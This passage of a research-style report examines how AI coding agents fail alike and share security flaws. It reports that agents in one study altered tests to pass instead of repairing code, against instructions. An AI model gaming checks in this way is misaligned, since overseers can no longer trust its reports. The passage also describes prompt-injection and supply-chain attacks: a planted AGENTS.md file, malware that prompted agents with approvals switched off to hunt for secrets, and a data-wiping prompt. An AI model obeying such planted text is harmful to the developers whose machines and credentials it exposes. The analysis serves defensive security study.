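Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program, but only a sixth of those on the shared inputs. The program with 10,469 failures had raised the average for single programs, and any two others could outvote it. Without that program, voting reduced the average number of failures from 173 to 123, a drop of 29% instead of 66%. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

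Eckhardt and Lee's model explains the poor result on the shared inputs. The difficulty of those inputs is 18 out of 48, or 37.5%, which is not far below the 50% at which voting stops helping.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of β, the fraction of failures that come from a common cause. About 40% of all failures were shared, or nearly 90% excluding the worst program. Both figures are far above the 10% used in the 200-team illustration, although here the common cause affected 18 of the 48 programs rather than all of them. The figures also come from versions of a single small program whose specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have seen it in training. Each configuration wrote only one version, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent varies from one attempt to the next.

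Few companies will run three versions of everything and vote, but shared misconceptions weaken code review by a second agent in the same way.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Twelve models attempted 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and each model wrote 75 programs per problem. The models had only a prompt and no harness to run and correct their code, so the results apply more to models than to complete agents.

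Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then had the rest vote in groups of three or five. They measured how much of the gain expected from voting among independent programs was achieved. For example, if single programs solve 80% of problems and voting among independent programs would solve 90%, then voting that solves 84% has achieved 0.4 of the expected gain.

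| Group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would allow, and only about a quarter when one model wrote all the versions. Using five versions instead of three hardly changed the result. The share of problems solved rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three versions and 91% with five.

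Mixing programming languages helped a little, but mixing prompts made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. A company is therefore unlikely to get much diversity from a single model by telling it to think differently.

Yet the groups from a single model were right more often than the mixed ones. With three versions, they solved 92% of problems, compared with 90% for mixed groups. With five, the figures were 94% and 91%. This advantage is largely a result of the filtering rather than of using a single model. For example, a strong model with 60 programs that pass the basic tests can form 34,220 different groups of three, while a weak model with 20 can form only 1,140. Strong models therefore make up most of the same-model groups and raise their average.

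Model quality mattered more than diversity, though. The strongest model, GPT-OSS, solved 98% of problems alone. Groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, the best pair in the experiment, solved 97%. A company that adds a weaker model for diversity may get more failures overall.

Counting failed tests can also make programs seem more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which involved working out which values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault, which was that they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid instead of examining its layout. Two agents could likewise introduce faults into a company's code that show different symptoms but need the same correction.

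The twelve models are older or smaller than those companies would choose for demanding work today. They include GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues consider such problems the best case for independent errors, because there is less to misunderstand, but a short problem also offers fewer ways to go wrong than a large system. A program can also pass every test and still contain a security flaw, so tests like these would miss security flaws that several models share.

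### Do better models fail more alike?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could become more or less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

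The rate of agreement expected from random choice is easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but only by two to seven percentage points after Kim and colleagues controlled for other features. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

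Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A buyer who chose both to avoid a monoculture would have gained almost nothing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, simply because both are usually right. Their measure subtracts this chance agreement and divides the rest by the most that was possible:

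similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, accounting for the probability each model assigns to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. On their scale, zero means that two programs share as many failed tests as expected by chance. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, scored 2.40. However, the strong models repeated their own mistakes from one attempt to the next.

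The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Most of the twelve models in the coding experiment were weak, so a strong model was usually compared with models that made simple errors it avoided. Strong models could make different mistakes from weak ones and still make similar mistakes to each other.

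A later test, in which models chose the better of two answers, supports this explanation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between a frontier model and one with openly available weights, it was only 0.07. If coding agents behave the same way, a company that buys the two best agents would get similar mistakes from both, and would have to accept a less accurate agent to get more variety. However, the experiment does not identify why the errors correlate, and judging answers is not the same as writing code.

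Multiple-choice tests also make joint failure look rarer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a set of models the same 79 science questions with and without a list of possible answers. At least one model got each question right when the answers were listed, but every model failed the same ten questions when they were not. With few options and many models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck, but a coding agent has no such list to choose from.

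### Tests on newer agents

Chen also gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems. The best model solved 82.5% of them, and all 18 failed on the same five (7.9%). With only five such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. Still, the observed rate was about three times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

Correlations between pairs of agents can't show how often a whole group fails on the same task. Suppose three agents attempt four tasks. If the first fails on tasks 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, each pair shares one failure and all three fail on task 1. If the third fails on tasks 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares one failure, but there is no task where all three fail. A company that wants to know whether its agents could all fail at once has to test them all on the same tasks.

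*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to ordinary maintenance. It tested five deployed agents on repairing 193 Python projects that had stopped working with current versions of Python and its libraries. Four of the agents were Claude Code, each running a model from a different developer, and the fifth was Codex with GPT-5.2.

The weakest of the five agents restored 36.8% of the projects and the best restored 51.8%, while at least one agent succeeded on 62.7%. Several agents together can restore noticeably more projects than one can. But all five failed on 72 projects, when they would have all failed on at most 15 if they had failed independently at those rates.

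All four agents with the Claude Code harness also sometimes changed the tests instead of repairing the program, although the instructions forbade it. When Lin and colleagues removed those changes, their success rates dropped to between 19.7% and 24.4%, while Codex still passed 49.7%. The four models came from different developers, which suggests that the harness or its instructions played a part. This isn't proof, because Codex differed from the others in both harness and model.

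Codex and Claude Code also had very different strengths. On 14 projects that needed coordinated changes throughout the code, Codex succeeded every time, while none of the Claude Code agents succeeded on more than two. Each agent had only one attempt per project, so luck affects the individual results, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

*Pairing Matters* (2026) separates the effects of the model and the harness more cleanly by running small models in six harnesses. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one harness but only five in all six. GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. Some of this variation may be chance, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another. Still, two teams that use the same model in different harnesses may share fewer failures than one would expect.

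A much weaker second agent may add nothing. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to write software and machine-checked proofs that it was correct. GPT-5.5 completed 33 projects. The three weaker agents completed 15 between them, all of which GPT-5.5 also completed. No agent completed the remaining ten.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a different partner can disappoint even when its errors are less correlated. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, then

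P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a company's main model is wrong 5% of the time. If a second model from the same family is also wrong 5% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models are wrong in 2.0% of cases. If the second model instead comes from another family, with a lower correlation of 0.26 but a 10% error rate, both models are wrong in 2.2% of cases.

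Gorbett and colleagues calculated those two average correlations from 15 models' judgments of whether statements were true, which they read from signals inside the models. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted by only a little, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Reviews by a second model show a clearer benefit. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that one review by the model that did the work plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The gain was smaller than independent reviewers would have achieved, and for code alone, a single review by the same model scored slightly higher than one by another model. A reviewer can also introduce errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5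 repaired three of Claude Opus 4.7's faulty programs but broke 13 that had worked.

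## Do shared habits leave the same exploitable flaws in many code bases?

When a coding agent leaves the same kind of security flaw in many programs, attackers benefit from the repetition only if they can predict the flaw, find deployed programs that have it, and attack them in much the same way. If an agent regularly omits limits on login attempts, all three steps are easy, because anyone can find a login page and try thousands of passwords. An agent may round numbers wrongly in internal reports just as consistently, but outsiders can't see the reports and would gain little from the error.

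### Predicting hidden flaws

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could predict an application's flaws from its visible features. The researchers had six models write web applications, scanned the code with two automated security tools, and recorded which warnings appeared with which features, such as logging in, uploading a file or paying. They built a table of these links for each model and used it to predict the warnings for new applications by the same model.

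The table ranks each flaw by how much more often it appears with a given feature than in the model's code generally:

score = log [P(flaw | feature) / P(flaw)] − penalty

If 30% of a model's payment code has a certain flaw, compared with 10% of all its code, the ratio is 3. The penalty lowers the scores of flaws that appear under many features, so that the most common warnings don't fill every list. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the table linked saving a new record to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command.

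The predictions also worked for kinds of application left out of the table. When Kordonsky and colleagues excluded a whole category, such as online shops, at least one prediction was right for up to 86% of the applications in that category. The predictions covered up to 85% of the warnings. An attacker would have to check only about five predicted warnings from one scanner and eight from the other.

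These figures overstate what an attacker could do, because one correct guess counts as a success and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that a flaw can be exploited. The tests covered only five applications per model in each category. The attacker must also know which model wrote the application, although a company that publicly commits to one coding agent reveals much of that information.

### Packages that do not exist

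The best-studied habit is package hallucination, in which a model refers to a software package that does not exist. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can upload a package. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the package names it invents, and register a malicious package under one of them. If the model later suggests that name to a developer who installs the package, the attacker's code runs.

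Until someone registers the package name, the mistake is mostly harmless because the installation fails and the developer notices. Once someone registers it, the installation no longer gives an error that would expose the mistake, and checking that the package exists offers no protection.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. They also reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten reruns, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably by repeating the prompts.

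In a narrower comparison of four models writing Python, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct package names the models invented were each produced by only one model. This result favors using several vendors, because a malicious package under one of those names would affect only users of the model that invented it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the November 2026 version of the study, which corrects the earlier ones, the models produced 199,840 answers, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

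The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov found, so most names still have limited reach. But the shared names come up far more often than the rest:

| Invented names | Number of names | Mentions | Mentions per name | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 | 24 (1.1%) |

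The shared names account for 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker who chooses names by how often they appear would pick many that work against users of every vendor. The 81% that Spracklen and colleagues report counts each name once, whether it appeared once or hundreds of times, so it makes a second vendor look more protective than it is.

Attackers can't register all of the shared names. Four belong to an organization that controls the first part of the name, and PyPI blocks some others. When Churilov showed an earlier, somewhat larger list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, they judged that outsiders could register 53 of the names.

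Using two vendors exposes a company to more invented names, but the names that only one model invents reach fewer teams. Using two operating systems involves the same trade-off. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 1,005 distinct names between them. Both models invented 344 of these, so each invented about 675 on average. A company that gave each model to half its teams would be exposed to 1,005 names instead of about 675, but about two-thirds of those names would reach only half the teams.

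Two models from the same company can share fewer names than two from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 17.6% of their combined names in common, below the 21.9% average for all pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, had 34.2% in common. Churilov suggests that shared training data or similar naming patterns could explain the overlap but can't tell which.

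*WildCode Revisited* (2025) tested newer models on prompts from real conversations, and its results suggest that these models make one-off mistakes instead of all inventing the same package. This finding and the earlier evidence of shared names can both be right if most invented names are rare and a few are common, as in Churilov's data. A smaller test could easily miss the common ones.

A weak second model could increase the number of invented packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one small open model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it recommended. The eight models tested invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended, about five times the rate of the worst model in Churilov's study.

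### Does anyone register the names?

Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names on April 30, 2026, and it stayed public until November 7. The other invented names remained unpublished, which created a natural experiment. People registered about 1% of the names in each group, whereas attackers watching for such lists should have registered the published names more often.

A closer comparison set the published names against unpublished ones of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. People registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in the share of names registered from 1% to about 10.5%, and few people may have seen the list. The result is therefore weak evidence that publishing such a list is harmless, but better evidence that most invented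 names are not registered quickly.

Of the 25 registered names, at least one carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty packages. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so some could be malicious and others defensive registrations by researchers.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests. Attackers may have chosen these names to imitate real packages, as they did long before language models, so this doesn't show that they had exploited the models' habits. But the models were still suggesting the names after the registries had removed the malware.

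A single registration could reach a large company. A typical shared name appeared about once in 7,700 answers. If each of 200 teams made 50 similar requests a day, the name would appear more than once a day on average. Real requests would cover a narrower range of topics than Churilov's prompts, so some names might appear much more often and others never.

Churilov tested models without tools, but a coding agent can look up a package before installing it. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, giving small models retrieved reference material reduced their average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. A lookup works best before an attacker has registered the name. After that, the agent has to judge whether the package is trustworthy, so some companies rely on lists of approved packages or delay the use of new ones.

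### Copying flaws from nearby code

A coding agent can also pick up flaws from the code it reads. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the same task twice, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

Their more realistic test used 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a serious memory error had once occurred. They removed the code at each place, described what it should do, and asked the agent to write it again. They did this in two versions of each project, one with the necessary safety check in similar code elsewhere and one without it. They then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error.

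All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. Their success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, with drops of 25 to 49 points for individual agents. The largest drop was for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, from 91% to 42%.

The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks that asked agents to write a new web application alongside existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The existing applications were only examples that the agent could ignore, whereas in the C and C++ projects it had to read the surrounding code to do the task. Insecure applications also did little harm when their kinds of flaws didn't apply to the new application.

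Instructions changed the size of the gap but did not close it. In the C and C++ projects, telling agents to follow the existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code or reminding them to write securely narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. A company that puts "follow our existing conventions" in every team's instruction file could spread its old flaws faster, although the same instruction helps when the existing code is good.

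Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, and the agents found the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they cited similar flawed code elsewhere. Without a request for review, three of the five agents never mentioned the flaw when they finished, and the highest rate for the other two was 11.8%.

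A routine request for review could thus catch many copied flaws, even when the agent that wrote them does the review. But Sun and colleagues asked the agents only about flawed code, so the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often they would raise false alarms about secure code. If false alarms were common, developers might start to ignore the agents' warnings.

### How a flaw could spread through one company

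Suppose a company's standard template for internal services lets any logged-in user open another user's records by changing a number in the web address. When teams ask their agents to add similar pages, the agents copy the template without adding the missing permission check. Each new page then becomes another example for later work. An attacker who finds the flaw in one service can try it on the rest, which is easier than predicting which flaws a model tends to produce across unrelated companies.

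Giving the teams different agents would not necessarily stop this, because every agent that Sun and colleagues tested copied flaws. In this case, the teams share flaws through the company's code. A weaker agent could even make a stronger one's work less secure by adding insecure examples for it to follow.

Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could accumulate in a cycle. They tested only one step, but a rough calculation from their results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the cycle would level off. With secure examples, 9% of its attempts failed, and with insecure examples 58% did. If the effect grows in proportion to x, the share of existing related code that is insecure, then

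insecure share of new code = 0.09 + 0.49x

As agents write more of the code, the share of insecure code, x, approaches 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%, the point where new code is as insecure as the old code. Copying would therefore roughly double the share from 9%, but would not make the whole code base insecure.

This calculation treats failed builds as insecure code and assumes that agents draw evenly on all the related code. An agent that keeps returning to one bad template would do worse. The 9% also comes from places where programmers had already made a serious error, so it is not an estimate for ordinary code. The calculation does show that fixing the examples matters as much as fixing the programs copied from them.

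### Three tools, similar weaknesses

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked whether three widely used assistants, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, make the same security mistakes. They asked each assistant for the same three scripts: one to collect product data from a website, one to send emails from a list, and one to sort new files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and grouped its findings into 17 classes of vulnerability.

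Nine of the 17 classes appeared in code from all three tools, and 14 appeared in at least two. (The published totals for each tool add up to one fewer than these figures imply, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong.) Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the kind of task rather than the tool.

The experiment is too small to settle the question. Each tool wrote each script only once, and another attempt might have produced different flaws. Claude Code, an AI agent, reviewed the scripts, and Kahn and Hastings did not confirm its findings by hand. If it tends to look for certain problems, its reviews would make the three tools seem more alike than they are.

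Kahn and Hastings also told the reviewer to list no more than five problems per script. It listed 45 across nine scripts, so it reached the limit every time. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence about whether one tool writes safer code. The limit could also have hidden some of the overlap, because a flaw that ranked fifth in one tool's script and sixth in the other's would count as a difference between the tools.

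The tools probably share some flaws because of the requests they were given. One request was for a script that fetches data from any web address the user supplies, and it didn't specify which addresses to refuse. All three tools wrote scripts that an attacker could point at a company's internal systems. A human programmer who followed the request literally might have done the same. If so, writing more careful requests would help more than adding a second vendor.

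### Counting published vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab has tried to count vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced into real software. The lab's *Bad Vibes*, published in April 2026, reports 74 confirmed cases from more than 43,000 security advisories. The lab rated 14 of them critical and 25 high. The project's public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, later listed 78 cases, covering May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026.

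For each published vulnerability, the tracker finds the change that fixed it and works backwards to the change that introduced it. It then looks for signs that an AI tool made the earlier change, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, an AI model judges whether that change caused the vulnerability (*Vibe Security Radar*).

This method misses AI-written code whose authors removed the markers, closed-source software, and vulnerabilities without a public fix. Only 24% of the advisories on the dashboard had a fix that the tracker could use. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, estimated that the true number of cases was five to ten times higher. That would be roughly 370 to 740 cases, but Zhao extrapolated from projects whose AI markers have mostly disappeared.

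The count cannot be used to estimate how often AI-written code is vulnerable, because nobody knows how much of the code behind the other advisories came from AI. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases, but this is partly because they leave the clearest markers, so the count cannot be used to rank the agents either.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. It most likely rose because developers were using agents for more work, though it would also rise if they marked more of their AI-written changes.

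Zhao expects the same flaw to appear in many projects, and told Georgia Tech that someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written code base can search thousands of others for it. The published count of 74 cases doesn't establish this. About 20 of them came from a single project, OpenClaw, and the recent OpenClaw cases on the dashboard include several different kinds of flaw. The tracker would have to group cases by the underlying mistake to show that one agent was repeating the same mistake across projects.

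### Has anyone attacked a shared habit?

None of these researchers reports an attack that exploited one coding agent's habit across many companies. The malicious package in Churilov's study came close, since someone registered it under a name that a model had invented. But the study gives no evidence that the package harmed anyone or that the attacker chose the name because of the model.

Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes the best demonstration. The researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and found that they repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". The real tool comes with a package called "huggingface_hub". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months.

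That is a lot of downloads for an unadvertised package, but it isn't the number of people an attacker would have caught. Automated systems copy and scan new packages, and one company can download the same package many times. Some people may also have guessed the wrong name without a model, because it looks natural.

Attacks that exploit a shared coding habit could also go unrecognized as related. A company that fixes an injection flaw has little reason to find out which agent wrote it. To find the link, investigators would have to trace break-ins at several companies to similar code from the same agent, and most of that code is private.

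## Can one attack or one faulty update reach every installation?

An attacker who relies on an agent's coding habits still has to find the flawed programs one at a time. Attacking the agent itself can be much faster, because its installations read similar material, load the same extensions and take updates from the same place. It can also give the attacker more access. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that a coding agent on a developer's laptop has the same access as the developer, including to passwords and login keys. Google warned in September 2026 that AI coding tools had greatly expanded the risk of supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*).

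An attacker can plant text for the agent to read, tamper with an extension or package, or exploit a flaw in the harness. None of the attacks described here reached every installation. When attackers tampered with updates, the number of victims depended largely on how many people installed the updates before someone noticed the tampering.

### Planted text

A model receives the developer's request and the contents of the files it reads as one stream of text, so it can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in a document. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, bug report or project file, and the agent carries them out with the developer's permissions.

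Installations share the model, which determines whether an agent follows a planted instruction, and the harness, which controls what the agent loads and which actions need approval. Planted text can affect only the agents that read it. Text in a company's private bug tracker might reach a few teams, but text in the documentation of a popular library could reach agents at thousands of companies. Instruction files are especially useful to attackers because agents load them automatically.

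One such file targeted Codex in October 2026. *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, describes an AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering rules, but it contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to a tool server the attacker had chosen, and install a malicious package. Forever Security's product blocked the package before installation, and the npm registry removed it.

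The researchers did not know how the AGENTS.md file got into the downloads folder, but noted that a website can place a file there without a click. Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, and the downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked in it. The same attack could have worked against any Codex user who had done so. This file targeted Codex's settings, but an attacker could adapt it for the other agents that read AGENTS.md.

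Two agents from one vendor can also share a weakness. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud division, acknowledged prompt injection problems in both agents. Ordinary search commands could run without the developer's approval, and invisible characters could obscure those commands. A team that moved from Amazon Q to Kiro would still have been exposed, although the attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file.

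### Does the same text work on several agents?

Agents from different vendors can be vulnerable to the same attack. Many websites publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site for AI models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found llms.txt files on 120 domains that referred to unclaimed resources, which an attacker could claim and use to supply malware. Claude, Codex and Hermes had all installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. These findings don't show how often each agent would do so.

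In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. The malware checked for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with the usual approval steps switched off, and prompted them to search the computer for sensitive files. The malware was already running and could prompt the agents directly, so this was not ordinary prompt injection, but it did try the same text on three products.

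Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyzes the files that the malware leaked. About half of the victims had Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q installed. Claude refused to help in almost a quarter of cases, and Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its harness blocked almost a quarter of the attempts because it limited Gemini to the project folder by default. Missing credit, expired logins and configuration errors stopped other attempts. The agents helped to steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

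The attackers also used three prompts, and the one that presented the search as a security test led to more refusals. A refusal rate therefore describes how an agent responds to particular wording, and an attacker who rewrites the prompt may get a different result. The security company's figures also come from computers with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the three models.

Switching vendors lowered this attack's chance of success but did not block it. The benefit to a company depends on whether the second agent replaces the first or runs alongside it on the same machine. Suppose a planted text succeeds against 50% of the teams that use agent A and 20% of those that use agent B, and that all 200 teams in a company read it.

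| Arrangement | Teams the attack is expected to reach |
|---|---|
| All 200 teams use A | 100 |
| 100 teams use A and 100 use B | 70 |
| All 200 teams use B | 40 |
| All 200 teams use both, and A and B fail independently | 120 |

Moving half of the teams to B protects 30 teams, but giving every team both agents exposes 20 more, because the attacker needs to fool only one agent. About 15% of the Nx victims had at least two of the three agents. The team counts also assume the attacker uses the same text everywhere. If the attacker writes a version for B that works as well as the one for A, splitting the teams no longer helps.

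Vyskočil and colleagues think having one agent supervise another could be effective, but they warn that an attacker who can trick one agent into malicious actions might also trick the second.

### Tampered extensions and packages

The second route is to compromise the update channel or a package that the agent or its tools depend on. One successful attack can reach every user who installs the tampered version before the vendor removes it. The attack doesn't depend on how the model responds, because the malicious code runs as part of the product.

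#### Amazon Q, July 2025

In July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub access token in the extension's build settings had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to change the public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

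The code contained a prompt that told the agent to wipe the computer and delete cloud resources. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the change entered the source code on July 13 and Amazon released it on July 17. Amazon discovered the problem on July 23, after outside researchers warned about it, and published a corrected version the next day.

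The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, though this figure covers more than version 1.84.0. Amazon's release process delivered the malicious code to customers, but AWS found that the attacker's syntax error had kept it from running, so it changed nothing on their systems.

#### Nx, August 2025

The attackers behind the malicious Nx packages got in through the project's automated checks. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that one check could run commands written into the title of a proposed code change. The attackers exploited this flaw to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages.

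The exposure lasted four hours according to Strumpflohner, and just over five according to Kurmi (2025). Nx is installed about 6 million times a week, or about 140,000 times in an average four hours. Many of these installs would have requested an older version or come from automated systems, so probably far fewer people received the malware.

Wiz found that the malware publicly leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. Other users may have run it without losing anything, because it uploaded data only from machines where it could create a GitHub repository in the victim's name. The agents contributed fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, found among more than 20,000 stolen files. The malware's ordinary code, which read tokens and settings directly, did far more of the damage. About half of the victims had none of the three agents, so avoiding them did not protect against the main theft.

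The attack continued after the packages were removed. Attackers then used at least 480 compromised accounts to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, including more than 700 from one organization. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the leaked files.

#### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use models from many companies through a single interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole credentials. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. Many developers had LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and tool servers installed it as a dependency, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

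A company might adopt LiteLLM so that it can switch between models and avoid relying on one vendor. Its teams would then all depend on LiteLLM, and malware in that package could steal the keys for every model they use at once.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that hosted the package, counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first report reached PyPI after 79 minutes, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package. If the downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 came before that first report and 57,000 while PyPI was responding. As with Lanyado's test package, the number of downloads overstates the number of victims.

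LiteLLM says the exposure lasted only about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, repeats that figure and dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC. PyPI's figure is more convincing, because PyPI received its first report after those 40 minutes would have ended. LiteLLM itself told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

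The attackers may also have interfered with the warnings. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub and that the project owner's account closed it. FutureSearch suspected that the attackers controlled that account.

Fixed version numbers limited the damage. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version, while the rest were pinned to a particular version. Pinning also kept users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, safe.

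#### Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026

On October 29, 2026, tampered copies of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor with its own competing agent. They were there from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, no more than 5,000 users may have received them.

The attack began at Fireworks, a supplier that helped Cursor train and run models. An attacker used a storage key that Fireworks had exposed to copy records of coding-agent sessions, most from 2025. A few of those records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's business tools, found another credential there, and used it to put the tampered copies on the servers that feed the marketplace.

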